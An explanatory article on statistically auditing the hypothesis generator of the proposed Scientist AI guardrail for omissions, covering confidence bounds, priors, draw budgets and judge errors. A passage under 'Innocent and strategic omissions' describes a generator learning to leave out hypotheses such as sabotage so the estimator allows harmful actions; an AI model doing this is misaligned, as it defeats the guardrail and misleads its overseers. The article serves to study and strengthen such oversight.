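# What a finite omission audit can certify about a theory generator

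## Theory generators and how an audit looks for omissions

A theory generator is the part of an AI system that takes a question and some evidence and proposes hypotheses to explain them. A second component, the estimator, assigns probabilities to these hypotheses, and the system combines them into an answer. The answer can be wrong because the estimator misjudged a hypothesis or because the generator never proposed the hypothesis that mattered.

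An omission audit tests whether a theory generator leaves out hypotheses it ought to propose. The auditor samples such hypotheses, asks the generator the corresponding questions, and records which hypotheses it omits. Because every audit is finite, a generator with a perfect score could still omit some hypotheses. How high the omission rate could be, and for which questions and hypotheses, depends on how the auditor ran the test.

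### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a proposed system built around a theory generator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) presented it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. A Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, and it would have no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for an agent. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the agent's proposed action causes harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Yoshua Bengio launched the Montreal organization LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build such a system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described that work as still in progress in November 2026.

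The 2025 version has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by weighing those theories. Each theory $T$ gets a posterior weight, the probability it deserves once the evidence is in. The weight is proportional to how probable the theory makes the observed data, multiplied by a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is then the weighted average of what the theories predict:

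$$P(Y \mid X, \text{data}) = \sum_T P(T \mid \text{data})\, P(Y \mid X, T).$$

Averaging over theories is supposed to prevent overconfidence. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is dangerous, a system that picks a single explanation may pick the other one, while an average still counts the danger. This works only if the theories being averaged include the one that implies danger. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that pushes the generator to "cover all the plausible hypotheses", though they also say that enumerating every theory is intractable and that a neural network will have to approximate the sum.

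LawZero's researchers described the two parts again in 2026, under new names. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes a generator that explores hypotheses about the world and an estimator that only supplies probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls them the Explainer and the Predictor and defines them more exactly. For any query, the Explainer decides which statements to consider by sampling a small set of latent statements, whose truth nobody has directly observed, along with an optional structure linking them, such as a chain. The Predictor supplies their truth values. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains in plainer terms that the Predictor learns to give well-calibrated probabilities that a statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model first learns which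 words follow which.

During training, the Explainer proposes statements, and the Predictor learns about unobserved causes by assigning probabilities to these statements. At run time, the Explainer can propose several sets of statements, which the Predictor evaluates and averages over. The safety paper treats the Explainer as a way to save computation and gives it no authority of its own about what is true.

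### What the estimator can and cannot catch

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator must meet a high standard of neutrality. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator evaluates each argument before it has any effect. They place this arrangement in a long tradition in computer science of pairing a powerful, untrusted prover with a limited, trustworthy verifier. They also compare it to a court that judges the charges the police bring.

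The argument is a good defense against bad proposals, but it does much less about missing ones. An estimator can give a foolish theory a probability near zero, but it cannot reject or promote a theory it never receives. This is harmless in a proof system, because the verifier accepts nothing if the prover withholds the proof. In a guardrail, however, leaving out the argument for harm lowers the estimated harm, and the action goes ahead. Nothing in the estimator's checking forces the Explainer to supply the missing argument, apart from one class of statements that the 2026 design requires the Explainer to include.

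Suppose only three theories, A, B and C, plausibly explain some evidence, and each implies a different probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |

The contributions add up to 0.191, so the estimated probability of harm is 19.1%. If the generator omits C, the weights of A and B rescale to 0.625 and 0.375, and the average falls to 0.01375, or about 1.4%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second. This happens even though the estimator makes no mistake about A or B, and C is a serious candidate that deserves a probability of one in five. Omitting A instead would raise the estimate to 37.2%, which is also wrong but errs on the side of blocking.

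The example assumes the rescaling, which suits the 2025 design better than the later one. In the later design, the Explainer's statements are each true or false, and the Predictor samples their truth values. With only A and B on the list, the Predictor would find both false 20% of the time and would then need a probability of harm for that case. A Predictor that had fully learned the posterior would return 0.9, bringing the average back to 19.1% even though C is not listed. A weaker one that returned, say, 0.02 would give an average of 1.5%. The error from an omission therefore depends on how well the Predictor can estimate this probability without the missing statement. It would be unwise to rely on the Predictor for this, since the design includes an Explainer because a finite Predictor is expected to do better when the relevant statements are explicit.

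The Predictor can also skip the Explainer and answer directly. Bengio and colleagues call the direct answer "system 1" and the averaged one "system 2", after Daniel Kahneman's names for fast and slow thinking, and they expect direct answers to be less coherent and more brittle on unfamiliar questions. Still, a direct answer gives something to compare the average with. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran that comparison on seven current language models, none of which had Scientist AI training. Each model gave the probability of an event directly, and in separate calls gave the pieces from which to compute it by averaging over an unobserved cause. The two routes differed on average by 0.08 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent of the seven. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.)

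In the three-theory example, the direct answer of 19.1% and the average of 1.4% differ by about 2.8 log-odds, more than seven times the worst of those averages. A gap that wide would be a reasonable warning sign, but it appears only if the direct answer has taken C into account. The Predictor learns about latent causes partly from the Explainer's proposals during training, so a theory that the Explainer never proposed there may be missing from both the direct answer and the average. The two would then match and both be wrong. The Potash experiment could not have shown this, because it listed every state of the unobserved cause, so no generator could omit one.

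### The terms of an audit

To test the generator itself, an auditor must first decide which hypotheses it should propose for each question. These hypotheses form the reference class. For scientific questions, the published literature is an obvious source, but the auditor still has to choose which hypotheses to include. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a language model to extract hypotheses from papers, with instructions to take only explicit hypotheses that are motivated in the paper and central to its argument, and to leave out minor ones confined to a single experiment. A reference class built this way would contain a field's main hypotheses but few of its minor ones, so a generator could miss all the minor ones and still pass the audit.

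An omission, or miss, is a hypothesis that should have been on the generator's list for a question but did not appear within the draw budget, which is the number of proposals the generator may make for that question. The definition needs a budget because generators sample, so the chance of a miss depends on the number of draws. If a generator proposes a hypothesis with probability $s$ on each independent draw, it misses the hypothesis in $k$ draws with probability $(1-s)^k$. For $s = 0.1$, that probability is about 35% with ten draws and 0.5% with fifty. An audit that allows fifty draws therefore provides little information about a deployed system that makes ten.

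The auditor does not usually check every question against every hypothesis. The audit distribution, written $D$ here, gives the probabilities with which the auditor draws pairs of question and reference hypothesis. One drawn pair, which the auditor scores as proposed or missed, is an audit item. The omission rate is the probability of a miss on an item from that distribution:

$$\theta = \Pr_{(q,h)\sim D}\big[\,h \text{ does not appear among } k \text{ proposals for } q\,\big].$$

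The choice of $D$ can change $\theta$ greatly even for the same generator. For example, suppose a generator always proposes A and B and never proposes C. If the auditor draws the three theories with equal probability, the omission rate is one third. If the auditor draws them in proportion to posterior weight, the rate is 20%, and if the auditor checks only the leading theory, it is zero.

A certificate is an upper bound on the omission rate, stated with its confidence level and all its conditions. For example, it might state with 95% confidence that this generator misses at most 1% of items from distribution $D$, given twenty proposals per question, this reference class and this rule for recognizing a match. (A standard binomial calculation gives roughly that bound when 300 independent items produce no miss.) The confidence level means that, over many repeated audits, at least 95% would yield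 a true bound. It is not the probability that this generator meets the bound, which would depend on a prior belief about generators as well as the audit.

### One item, from draw to score

Accident investigation is a convenient setting because investigators routinely have to list rival explanations. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for hypothesis discovery by language models, casts the model as a safety investigator, gives it the factual record of an incident, and requests several hypotheses, each with its evidence and a category (causal, latent or intervention). An auditor could put the same sort of question to a theory generator.

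Suppose the record describes a chemical storage tank that overflowed at night. The level reading stayed flat for two hours beforehand, and technicians had closed a maintenance ticket on the tank that afternoon. Human investigators have supplied three reference hypotheses: the level sensor stuck, the technicians left the high-level alarm switched off after their work, or the operator misread the display. The auditor randomly draws one item, which pairs the tank record with the hypothesis about the switched-off alarm.

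The auditor now gives the generator the record and the request for hypotheses, without hinting at which hypothesis is under test, and collects twenty proposals. A judge, who may be a person or another model, compares each proposal with the reference hypothesis. Proposal 4 is a stuck sensor, which is sensible but matches a different entry in the reference class, so it does not count for this item. Proposal 11 is inadequate safety barriers, which is too general to match because it would fit almost any overflow. Proposal 16 is "nobody re-armed the alarm after the afternoon's maintenance". Its wording differs from the reference but the mechanism is the same, so the judge records a match and the item scores as proposed. Without proposal 16, the item would score as a miss, however good the other nineteen were.

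Proposal 11 is the most open to dispute. A judge who accepts it will accept vague proposals everywhere, and the audit will report hardly any omissions. The auditor therefore has to fix the matching rule before looking at the output. The auditor also has to word the question carefully. The benchmark's prompt specifies hypotheses that go beyond "surface-level observations or obvious takeaways", and a generator that follows this instruction may leave out an obvious cause. If the reference class includes obvious causes, the auditor will count omissions that the question produced.

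### Innocent and strategic omissions

A generator can omit a theory simply because its training never found it. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues picture the space of theories as a landscape in which altitude is probability, and the generator in training as a nearly blind traveler who carries only an altimeter. The traveler can guess from the terrain where other mountains might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every point on the map. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories, so that any theory it still lacks is at least not one that scientists had already proposed.

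A generator may also omit a theory strategically, because of what the estimator would conclude from it. The March paper's tolerance for self-serving arguments leaves room for this, since omitting C can serve the same end as a bad argument for A. The later safety paper bases part of its case for safety on the Explainer's output. Bengio and colleagues expect that if the system can put its knowledge into words, an explanation involving a hidden agent should appear among the sampled explanations, where auditors can read it. They acknowledge that internal representations the Explainer never expresses could hold different beliefs.

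The count of misses does not show whether the generator failed to find a theory or learned to leave it out. Four misses in 400 items could be four obscure corrosion mechanisms that its search never reached, or four cases of insider sabotage that it had learned to avoid mentioning. An auditor who read the missed items would be suspicious of the second set, but the generator might have missed those because its training data contained few cases of sabotage.

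## The upper bound when no omission is observed

The bound of about 1% after 300 clean items comes from a short calculation that works for any event that has not happened in a known number of tries.

### From a clean audit to a bound

Suppose a generator has omission rate $\theta$, so it passes a randomly drawn item with probability $1-\theta$. If the items are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. (Items that share a question often aren't independent, and $n$ then overstates the evidence.)

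In an audit of 100 items, a generator that misses 1% of items has a 37% chance of passing them all. At an omission rate of 2% the chance is 13%, and at 5% it is only 0.6%. A clean result is therefore easy to reconcile with a rate of 1% and hard to reconcile with a rate of 5%. To get a bound, the auditor picks a cutoff, usually 5%, and rules out every omission rate that would produce a clean audit less often than that. The largest rate that survives, $\theta_U$, satisfies

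$$(1-\theta_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 100$, the hundredth root of 0.05 is 0.9705, which gives a bound of 2.95%.

Taking logarithms of the equation gives $n\ln(1-\theta_U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. Since $\ln(1-\theta)$ is close to $-\theta$ when $\theta$ is small, $\theta_U \approx 3/n$. This approximation is always a little higher than the exact bound, so an auditor who uses it will not understate the bound.

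| Clean items | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

For a cutoff of $\alpha$, the bound is approximately $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$ at confidence level $1-\alpha$. The numerator is 2.30 for 90% confidence, 3.00 for 95% and 4.61 for 99%. Keeping the same bound at 99% confidence instead of 95% therefore takes about 50% more items. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many database records match a criterion, and uses the 90% version. When a sample contains no matches, the service reports "fewer than" the upper limit, because the sample can't justify the certainty of an interval from zero to zero.

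Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. Its usual source is "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, although Louis had treated the same problem in *The American Statistician* two years earlier. The 1983 article's examples included a surgeon with a perfect record so far and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

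The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, where $\hat\theta$ is the observed rate. It is no use here because it is zero whenever $\hat\theta$ is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that clinical studies without adverse events often report no interval because the usual approximations don't apply.

### When the audit finds misses

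One miss doesn't make an audit worthless, but it does raise the bound. The auditor now looks for the omission rate at which a result this good or better would have a 5% chance. With $x$ misses, the upper limit solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\theta_U^{\,i}(1-\theta_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. For zero misses, only the first term remains, which gives the earlier equation. For a given number of misses and confidence level, the limit at large $n$ is close to a constant divided by $n$. Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference for physicists who set limits on rare processes, tabulates these constants.

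| Misses | Approximate 95% bound | Bound for 300 items | Items needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.56% | 773 |

Four misses in 400 items, for example, are an observed rate of 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.3%.

Statistical software can return a higher limit for the same clean audit, because most packages compute a two-sided interval when a user requests a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. A two-sided interval splits the 5% error equally between its two ends. The upper end solves $(1-\theta_U)^n = 0.025$, and since $\ln(1/0.025) = 3.69$, the limit is about $3.69/n$. For 300 clean items, that is 1.22%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided bound. When the audit finds no omissions, the lower end is zero and can't be wrong, so half the error allowance goes unused and the upper limit alone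 has 97.5% confidence. An auditor who only wants to know how high the omission rate could be should choose the one-sided bound before seeing the results. The Particle Data Group warns that choosing between one-sided and two-sided limits after looking at the data can push the true coverage below the stated level.

### How many items to draw

To plan an audit, the auditor turns the formula around. Certifying an omission rate of at most $\theta_0$ with no misses takes

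$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta_0)}$$

items, which comes to 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at the second figure for software that reads financial documents. Each tenfold reduction in the target takes ten times as many clean items, so sampling soon becomes impractical. To certify a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester would need about three billion runs of a program without a single failure.

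The auditor has to fix the number of items and the passing rule in advance. Suppose the plan is 299 items with no misses, and the generator misses one. Because the table above shows that 473 items with one miss also certify 1%, the auditor draws another 174 and passes the generator if it gets all of them. A generator with an omission rate of exactly 1% passes the original audit 5.0% of the time. The extension adds 2.6 percentage points, which raises its chance of passing to 7.6%, so the certificate no longer has 95% confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tests of whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks, where a clean result means the agent never succeeds. If evaluators choose the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing responses, or also allow certification after some successes, the combined rule needs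 its own calibration.

The generator has to stay fixed too. If its developers respond to a miss by retraining it, they have a new generator, and the auditor can conclude nothing certain about its omission rate from the earlier clean items. Testing the new generator on those items again is worse, since the developers may have trained it on them. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), which studies search systems that select documents for later review, makes a fixed system a condition of all its guarantees. Developers may use one set of labels to design the system, but the certificate must come from labels that nobody has examined before the design is final.

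Separate bounds for several kinds of question require more clean items. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is higher. A simple remedy is to divide the allowed error probability among the bounds (the Bonferroni correction). For 95% confidence in five bounds together, each bound uses $\alpha = 0.01$, and certifying an omission rate of at most 1% takes 459 clean items per kind instead of 299.

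An auditor who wants a single bound on the average omission rate across kinds of question should pool the items. If three kinds count equally and each has 299 items with no observed omission, each separate bound is about 1%, and so is their average. Pooling all 897 items bounds the average omission rate at 0.33%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three on related grounds, because its limits are pessimistic and combining several of them makes the result even more so.

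### Which generators a clean audit can tell apart

A clean audit is good evidence against high omission rates and poor evidence about low ones. The chance of passing shows how quickly its power runs out:

| True omission rate | Chance of passing 299 items | Chance of passing 2,995 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 5.0% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 22% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5.0% |
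| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

A generator that misses one item in a thousand passes the 299-item audit about three times in four. The audit is nearly useless for checking that the omission rate is below 0.1%, because a generator ten times better would pass only somewhat more often. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same weakness in safety tests for language models. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would have a 73.1% chance of a clean result on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT and a 59.4% chance on the 520 in AdvBench.

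Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. After 299 clean items, the odds of a 0.1% omission rate against a 1% rate rise by a factor of 15, but the odds of 0.01% against 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that evaluators should report the upper bound, not just that they saw no failures. A clean result on AdvBench, for instance, supports a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174.

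The table also shows that the 299-item audit often fails good generators. A generator with an omission rate of 0.5% satisfies a 1% requirement, yet it fails this audit 78% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) presents the rule, with its 22% chance of passing such a generator, as an example of sound error control, and it is sound if the auditor cares only about keeping bad generators out. But failing good generators wastes work, and it tempts people to explain away the miss or to try again with fresh items until an audit finds no omissions.

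A larger audit that allows a few misses passes good generators more often than one that allows none. An audit of 773 items that allows up to three misses still certifies a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. A generator that misses 0.1% of items passes it 99% of the time, compared with 74% for the zero-miss audit, and one that misses 0.5% passes 46% of the time, compared with 22%. The larger audit is usually better if audit items are easy to obtain.

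### Sampling from a finite list

So far, each item has been a fresh draw from the audit distribution, so the same pair of question and hypothesis could come up twice. Often the auditor instead has a finite list and draws from it without repeats. Each clean item then leaves one fewer item that could be a miss, so the bound falls faster.

Let the list contain $N$ reference hypotheses, of which the generator misses $M$. The auditor checks $n$ of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding no miss is

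$$\Pr(\text{no miss}) = \binom{N-M}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n},$$

which is the zero case of the hypergeometric distribution, as *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) states it in general form. The upper bound is the largest $M$ for which this chance is still above 5%.

Take a list of 200 with 100 checked and no misses. If the generator misses four hypotheses on the list, the chance that all four are in the unchecked half is

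$$\frac{100}{200}\cdot\frac{99}{199}\cdot\frac{98}{198}\cdot\frac{97}{197} = 6.1\%.$$

If the generator misses five hypotheses on the list, the chance of observing no omission drops to 3.0%. This rules out five at 95% confidence but not four, so the upper bound is four. The binomial formula gives a higher bound of 2.95% of the 200 hypotheses, or nearly six.

| Checked out of 200, all clean | Most that can be missing | Binomial bound × 200 |
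|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 150 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 190 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the auditor has checked the whole list and knows that it contains no misses, while the binomial formula still allows for up to three. The row above shows that to certify with 95% confidence that a list contains no misses, the auditor has to check 95% of it, because a single missing hypothesis could be anywhere on the list.

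For a long list and a small sample, the two bounds are almost the same, and the binomial one stays valid because drawing without repeats only makes a clean sample less likely. The sample size then depends on how many misses the auditor wants to rule out. Ruling out ten or more on a list of 10,000 takes about 2,600 clean items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that cleverer sampling can't improve much on this when the auditor is looking for relevant documents among the $N_0$ that a search left out. Any valid audit that can rule out $m$ missed documents must inspect on the order of $N_0/m$ of them, even if it chooses each one based on earlier results. A simple random sample matches this up to a constant factor.

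The finite-list (hypergeometric) bound treats each hypothesis on the list as either always missing or always present, but a generator that samples its proposals may include a hypothesis in one run and omit it in the next. Suppose it omits each of the 200 hypotheses independently with probability 1%. It then includes the whole list in 13% of runs. An auditor who checks the full list in one of those runs correctly concludes that the run omitted nothing, but the omission rate over future runs is still 1%. The binomial bound is the right one for that future rate, even after a check of the full list. The hypergeometric bound is for a deterministic generator or for a stored set of proposals that the system will actually use.

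### What the 95% refers to

Hanley and Lippman-Hand told doctors that after $n$ uneventful cases they could be "95% confident that the chance of this event is at most 3 in n". The 95% is a coverage probability, which means that at least 95% of repeated audits would give a true bound. Most readers will naturally but wrongly take it as the probability that the chance is below $3/n$. The Particle Data Group notes that coverage probability has no meaning for one fixed interval, and Hanley (2026), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, concedes that users still often misinterpret confidence intervals after nearly a century of teaching and warnings.

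The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 generators with 299 items each, and 950 of them miss 1.1% of items while the other 50 miss 0.1%. About 35 of the worse generators and about 37 of the better ones pass without a miss. The auditor certifies that all 72 miss at most 1% of items, which is false for 35 of them, nearly half.

The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee. Generators that missed an item received higher bounds, all of them true, so only 35 of the 1,000 audits, or 3.5%, gave a false bound. But all the false bounds came from clean audits, which are the ones people will quote. If every generator in the batch missed 1.1% of items, every clean audit would yield a false certificate, even though the procedure would still give a true bound more than 95% of the time.

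The probability of a low omission rate after a clean audit therefore depends on how common low rates were before it. In this batch, 5% of all the generators met the 1% limit, compared with 52% of those that passed the audit. An auditor of a single new generator has no batch to count and needs a prior probability instead.

### Adding a prior

The simplest prior treats every omission rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ clean items, Bayes' rule multiplies this flat prior by $(1-\theta)^n$, and the probability that the omission rate is at most $b$ becomes

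$$\Pr(\theta \le b \mid n \text{ clean items}) = 1 - (1-b)^{n+1}.$$

Under a flat prior, 299 clean items give a 95.1% posterior probability that the omission rate is below 1%. For $n$ clean items, the 95% upper bound under this prior is about $3/(n+1)$, almost the same as the $3/n$ given by the rule of three. Someone who reads a 95% certificate as a 95% probability is therefore, in effect, assuming a prior close to the flat one.

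The same prior gives Laplace's rule of succession: after $n$ clean items, the probability of a miss on the next item is $1/(n+2)$. After 299 clean items, that is 1 in 301, or 0.33%. The probability that the next $m$ items are all clean is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, so even after a clean audit of 299 items, a second audit of 300 has only an even chance of coming out clean.

The flat prior is implausible for a generator worth auditing, because it gives a 50% probability to omission rates above one half and only 1% to rates below 1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to it on these grounds in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), and show that other supposedly neutral priors give very different answers when the count is zero. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives a bound of about $1.9/n$, or 0.64% after 299 clean items. Priors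 with even more weight near the two ends can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the data contained many misses. But data with no misses rule out high rates while doing little to distinguish between low ones, so the bound depends on the shape of the prior near zero.

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on real information instead. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, which 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and it is reasonable to expect a similar rate from the new one. They choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% limit falls to 0.11% and the mean to 0.022%. Most of the difference from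 the rule of three comes from the prior, whose 95% limit was already well below 1.8%. For a theory generator, the equivalent information would be the results of audits on earlier generators of the same kind, but a new training method might make those results a poor guide.

They also warn against using an upper bound in a further calculation as if it were the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gives a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate was lower and gives 5.3%, so the supposedly conservative limit made the disorder look less likely. An auditor who needs an expected omission rate for a later calculation should likewise use the mean of the posterior distribution,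 not its upper end.

An auditor who cannot defend a full prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial prior and uses the worst case for whatever that prior leaves unspecified. Engineers have developed the method for software such as nuclear protection systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) frames the problem as finding the least confidence an assessor should have, after a number of executions, that the failure rate is within a bound. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the corresponding worst-case probability that software will run without failure in the future.

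The same approach applies to omission rates. Suppose the auditor will commit only to a 70% probability that the rate is at most 1%. In the worst case, the 70% is all on a rate of exactly 1% and the other 30% is on a rate just above it. A clean audit is then almost equally likely under either rate, so the probability stays at 70% however many items the generator passes.

To make progress, the auditor has to give some probability to the generator being clearly better than required. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the omission rate is at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the limit $b$. The worst case puts all of $\pi$ at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $b$, which gives

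$$\Pr(\theta \le b \mid n \text{ clean items}) \ge \frac{\pi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\pi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\pi)(1-b)^n}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, $b = 1\%$ and 299 clean items, the right-hand side reaches 95% when $\pi$ is about 56%. This means that an auditor who initially gave a 56% probability that the generator misses at most one item in a thousand can be 95% sure after the clean audit that its omission rate is below 1%. An auditor who initially gave that a 10% probability can be only 62% sure, and would need 569 clean items to reach 95%.

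## What counts as one independent trial

The bounds so far assume $n$ independent trials, each scored correctly. An auditor can break these assumptions by giving the generator more draws than it will get in use, accepting proposals that don't really match, counting related hypotheses as separate evidence, or repeating the audit until it passes. Each makes a certificate look stronger than it is, often by a large factor.

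### The draw budget

By the earlier formula $(1-s)^k$, a generator that proposes a hypothesis on 1% of draws has a 0.7% chance of missing it in 500 draws, but an 82% chance of missing it in 20.

A certificate for a large budget does imply something about a smaller one, though not much. Let $\theta_K$ be the omission rate with the audit's $K$ draws and $\theta_k$ the rate with the $k$ draws of real use. An item's miss probability at $k$ draws is its miss probability at $K$ draws raised to the power $k/K$. Averaging over items gives, by Jensen's inequality,

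$$\theta_k \le \theta_K^{\,k/K}.$$

For a system that makes 20 draws, a certified omission rate of 1% then guarantees only the following:

| Draws allowed in the audit | Guaranteed bound at 20 draws |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1% |
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 500 | 83% |

These are worst cases, which occur when every hypothesis is equally hard to find. Most generators would do better, but the certificate can't show that. An audit can safely use fewer draws than real use, because extra draws can't reduce the number of hypotheses found.

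An auditor who has already collected 500 draws can score only the first 20 or use all of them. If $c$ of the $K$ draws match, the chance that a random 20 contain no match is $\binom{K-c}{20}/\binom{K}{20}$, which is 81% for five matches in 500. Using all the draws this way gives a fractional estimate for each item, so the zero-miss formula no longer applies to the total. The probability of no match is the complement of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces pass@k and its unbiased estimator to HumanEval, a programming benchmark. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) comes closer to an omission audit because it fixes $k$ in advance and counts how many distinct useful outcomes the $k$ attempts recover.

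Taking more draws in real use helps less if the generator strongly favors a few hypotheses. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive a limit in *HypoSpace* for a generator that puts a share $\alpha$ of its probability on a few favorites. After $N$ draws, the expected number of distinct valid hypotheses is at most the number of favorites plus $N(1-\alpha)$. If five favorites have 98% of the probability, 100 draws yield at most seven distinct valid hypotheses on average, even if fifty fit the evidence. A hypothesis with probability $s$ takes on the order of $1/s$ draws to find, and one with probability zero will not be found with any number of draws.

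All of this assumes that the draws are independent. The chance of a miss is different if a system requests twenty hypotheses in a single response, or uses its earlier proposals to avoid repeating them. The auditor should use the deployed system's procedure and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behavior.

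### Deciding whether a proposal matches

The judge who compares proposals with the reference hypothesis can make two kinds of error. In the storage-tank example, a lenient judge might accept "inadequate safety barriers" as a match for the switched-off alarm and so record a miss as a success. A strict judge might reject a correct proposal because of its wording.

Let $f$ be the fraction of true misses that the judge scores as found. The audit then records misses at a rate of $\theta(1-f)$, and a clean result bounds that rate at about $3/n$. The bound on the omission rate itself is therefore

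$$\theta_U \approx \frac{3}{n(1-f)}.$$

If the judge lets through a fraction $f = 0.2$ of the misses, the upper bound on the miss rate after $n = 300$ clean items is 1.25% instead of 1%. If the judge lets half of the misses through, the bound is 2%. An auditor who wants to certify a miss rate of at most 1% with $f = 0.2$ needs 373 clean items instead of 299.

The draw budget also affects $f$, because every extra proposal gives the judge another chance to accept a false match. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated proposals, and these errors are independent. The errors would then turn 18% of true misses into matches with 20 proposals per item, and 99% with 500, so an audit with 500 proposals per item would rarely detect a miss.

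Some published checks of AI judges are encouraging. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to decide whether reported software flaws matched known ones. Two security researchers labeled 50 of the findings without seeing the model's decisions, and the model agreed with them on 48. Both disagreements were real matches that the model rejected. A check of every match it accepted in the full evaluation found one error.

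To measure $f$, the auditor has to look only at true misses and count how many the judge accepts. Neither agreement with people nor the accuracy of accepted matches measures it. If the generator misses 1% of items, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 99% of the time and 99% of its accepted matches are correct, but it catches no misses.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model that matched reviewers' complaints to known errors in a text. The test paired each review with an error from a different text, so any match would be false. The model accepted 0 of 298 such pairs on one dataset and 3 of 300 on another. Both rates are low, but errors from a different text are probably easy to reject. The near misses in an omission audit address the right question and are wrong only about the mechanism, so $f$ could be much higher there.

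A good generator produces few true misses. If its omission rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 items would contain about one. The auditor can create artificial ones by taking items on which the generator succeeded, having people delete every matching proposal, and giving the judge the remaining proposals. Real misses from earlier audits are also worth including, because a judge may do worse on the unusual hypotheses that generators tend to miss.

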